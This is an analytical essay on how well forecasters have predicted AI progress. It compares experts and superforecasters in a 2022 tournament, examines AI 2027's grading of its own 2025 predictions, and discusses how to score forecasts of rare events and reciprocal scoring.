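Forecasts about AI now have a short track record. By the Forecasting Research Institute's latest count, 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament have known outcomes. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what AI later achieved. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY test mathematics, general knowledge and reading, respectively.

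| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Multiplying the ratios in the four rows favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but that treats the rows as independent evidence. All four probably reflect a single surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, so a factor of two to four in the experts' favour would be more reasonable.

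Climate specialists did worse than the superforecasters on the questions about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air that year, the specialists' median forecast was 60 times the actual figure and the superforecasters' was 32 times. Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' only on AI.

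Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two very simple rules, one that assumes nothing changes and one that extends the current trend. The median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts and perhaps slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but no more accurate than extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, so their success is weaker evidence for trend extrapolation in AI than it looks.

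The institute's newer panel seems so far to share the tournament's main error. Most of its forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks, though not how much AI speeds up people's work.

People closer to the field have made the opposite mistake. Participants in a forecasting survey for 2025 expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by the end of the year, and the best model got 81%. But they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Ajeya Cotra scored her own forecasts from a survey for the same year on Planned Obsolescence, and she had also been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Because AI forecasters have erred in both directions, a reader can't tell which way to adjust a new forecast for bias.

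### Grading AI 2027

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is an unusually detailed attempt by forecasters to check their own predictions. For each quantity AI 2027 predicted, they estimated how fast the real world was moving compared with the scenario, so 0.5 means half as fast. In February the overall figure was about 0.65.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
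| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on several choices. The team averaged over categories of prediction because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, and it didn't want those to dominate. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%. The 65% also depends on which forecast is used for METR's time horizons. They were growing at 66% of the pace in the graph the project originally published, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a corrected central forecast from the same model, they were slightly ahead, at 104%.

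By August the team put the pace at 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Some of the rise came from the change in method, which dropped the team's older predictions, including mid-2025 benchmark scores that had been much too high. Its largest remaining error was about how much public attention AI would get. The scenario also had China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened.

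To turn a pace into a date, the project stretches the time since the scenario's publication in April 2025. If an event in the story happens at the start of 2027, the formula is

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ pace.

With a pace of 75% this gives mid-2027, and with 60% it gives early 2028, assuming the pace stays the same. In November Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was already speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later, so actual progress was ahead of the scenario on the measure that matters most for fast futures.

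The exercise is weak because the people who wrote the scenario are grading their own predictions. A measure of pace is also not a score of the forecast's accuracy. To shift weight between a fast view and a slow one, a reader needs to know what the slow view predicted for the same quantities, and few people who expect slow progress have made predictions that specific.

### Forecasts of very rare events

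People can't judge from even a long track record whom to believe about very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

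It takes so many forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart because they differ on only one event in a hundred, and even there their expected scores barely differ, while luck moves both scores a lot. If the cautious forecaster's floor is *f*, the truthful one's average advantage is of the order of *f*² under the logarithmic score and *f*³ under the Brier score. The number of forecasts needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so it is roughly 1/*f*⁴ or 1/*f*⁶. With *f* = 0.01, that is about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

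Those figures assume that the two forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, they get identical scores on 99% of them, most of the luck cancels out, and about 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those questions would have a true probability below 1%, so roughly 1,000 forecasts would be enough if a judge asked only questions of that kind. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that nobody can detect this error is therefore too strong in general, but it holds for human extinction. Nobody has a thousand settled questions that resemble extinction, so nobody can tell from a track record whether the superforecasters' 0.38% should have been 0.004%.

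They also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up, because the logarithmic score penalizes a mistaken zero so severely. They think an unsure forecaster should report the upper end of her range, but they acknowledge in a footnote that a proper scoring rule rewards her for reporting the mean. If she thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, the mean is about 3.4%, far above her middle value of 0.1%, and it is also the figure to act on.

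Few forecasts put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 anywhere near 1%, so comparing forecasters doesn't require as many questions as it would for rare events. If about 40 independent events each had a true probability of 40%, a forecaster who said 40% would very probably outscore one who said 15%. But it is hard to find 40 independent questions about AI, because a single breakthrough can decide a dozen benchmark questions at once.

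### From benchmarks to transformation

A forecaster could predict benchmark results very well and still predict poorly what AI will do to science. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with people's views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Skill may still carry over from one kind of question to the other, but the accurate forecasters included people with both higher and lower estimates of the risk, so their accuracy gives no reason to favor either view.

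Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones well will probably predict later ones well too. They doubt that this skill extends to predicting AI's consequences, because an AI's good exam results don't even show whether it will replace workers. The forecasts for 2025 support their doubt, since people who overestimated benchmark results underestimated revenue, even when forecasting only a year ahead.

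A reader can discount a group's record to allow for the chance that its skill won't carry over to the forecast being judged. Suppose one group's results on benchmarks would justify trusting it over another by 80 to 20 if the skill carried over completely, and by 50 to 50 if it didn't carry over at all. If the reader thinks the first case has a 30% chance and the second 70%, she should trust the first group by about 59 to 41.

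A forecaster's record deserves a smaller discount when it comes from questions closer to the one being judged. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend forecasting how AI changes people's work and the labour market, although such outcomes are harder to define. Some of the tournament's questions for 2030 do this, including those on labour force participation in rich countries and the share of American output that comes from software and information services. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one.

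### Paying forecasters to predict one another

The 2022 tournament's bonuses for predicting what other participants would say are an example of reciprocal scoring, which lets organisers reward forecasters long before anyone knows the outcome. If everyone works hard and has nothing else to go on, a forecaster's best guess about what others will say should be their own best estimate of the truth. Researchers tested the method on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, where it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

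Narayanan and Kapoor point out that scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's forecasts requires two assumptions, that effort brings people closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Both are doubtful for extinction, where there is little evidence to study and the tournament's published medians are easy to copy. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 35% but expects a group that has seen a published median of 15% to settle on 18%. If she is right about the group, answering 18% gives her a squared error of zero, while answering 35% gives her 0.029.

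For 2036 the first assumption is more plausible, because new measurements appear every few months and someone who studies them should learn something. Reciprocal scoring could then pay people to study them now, and could show whether the fast and slow camps understand each other well enough to predict each other's numbers. It can't correct an error that both camps share, since a forecaster who noticed the error would lose money by saying so. Organisers could reduce copying by asking about quantities for which nobody has published a median, but medians for the date of AGI have already been published.
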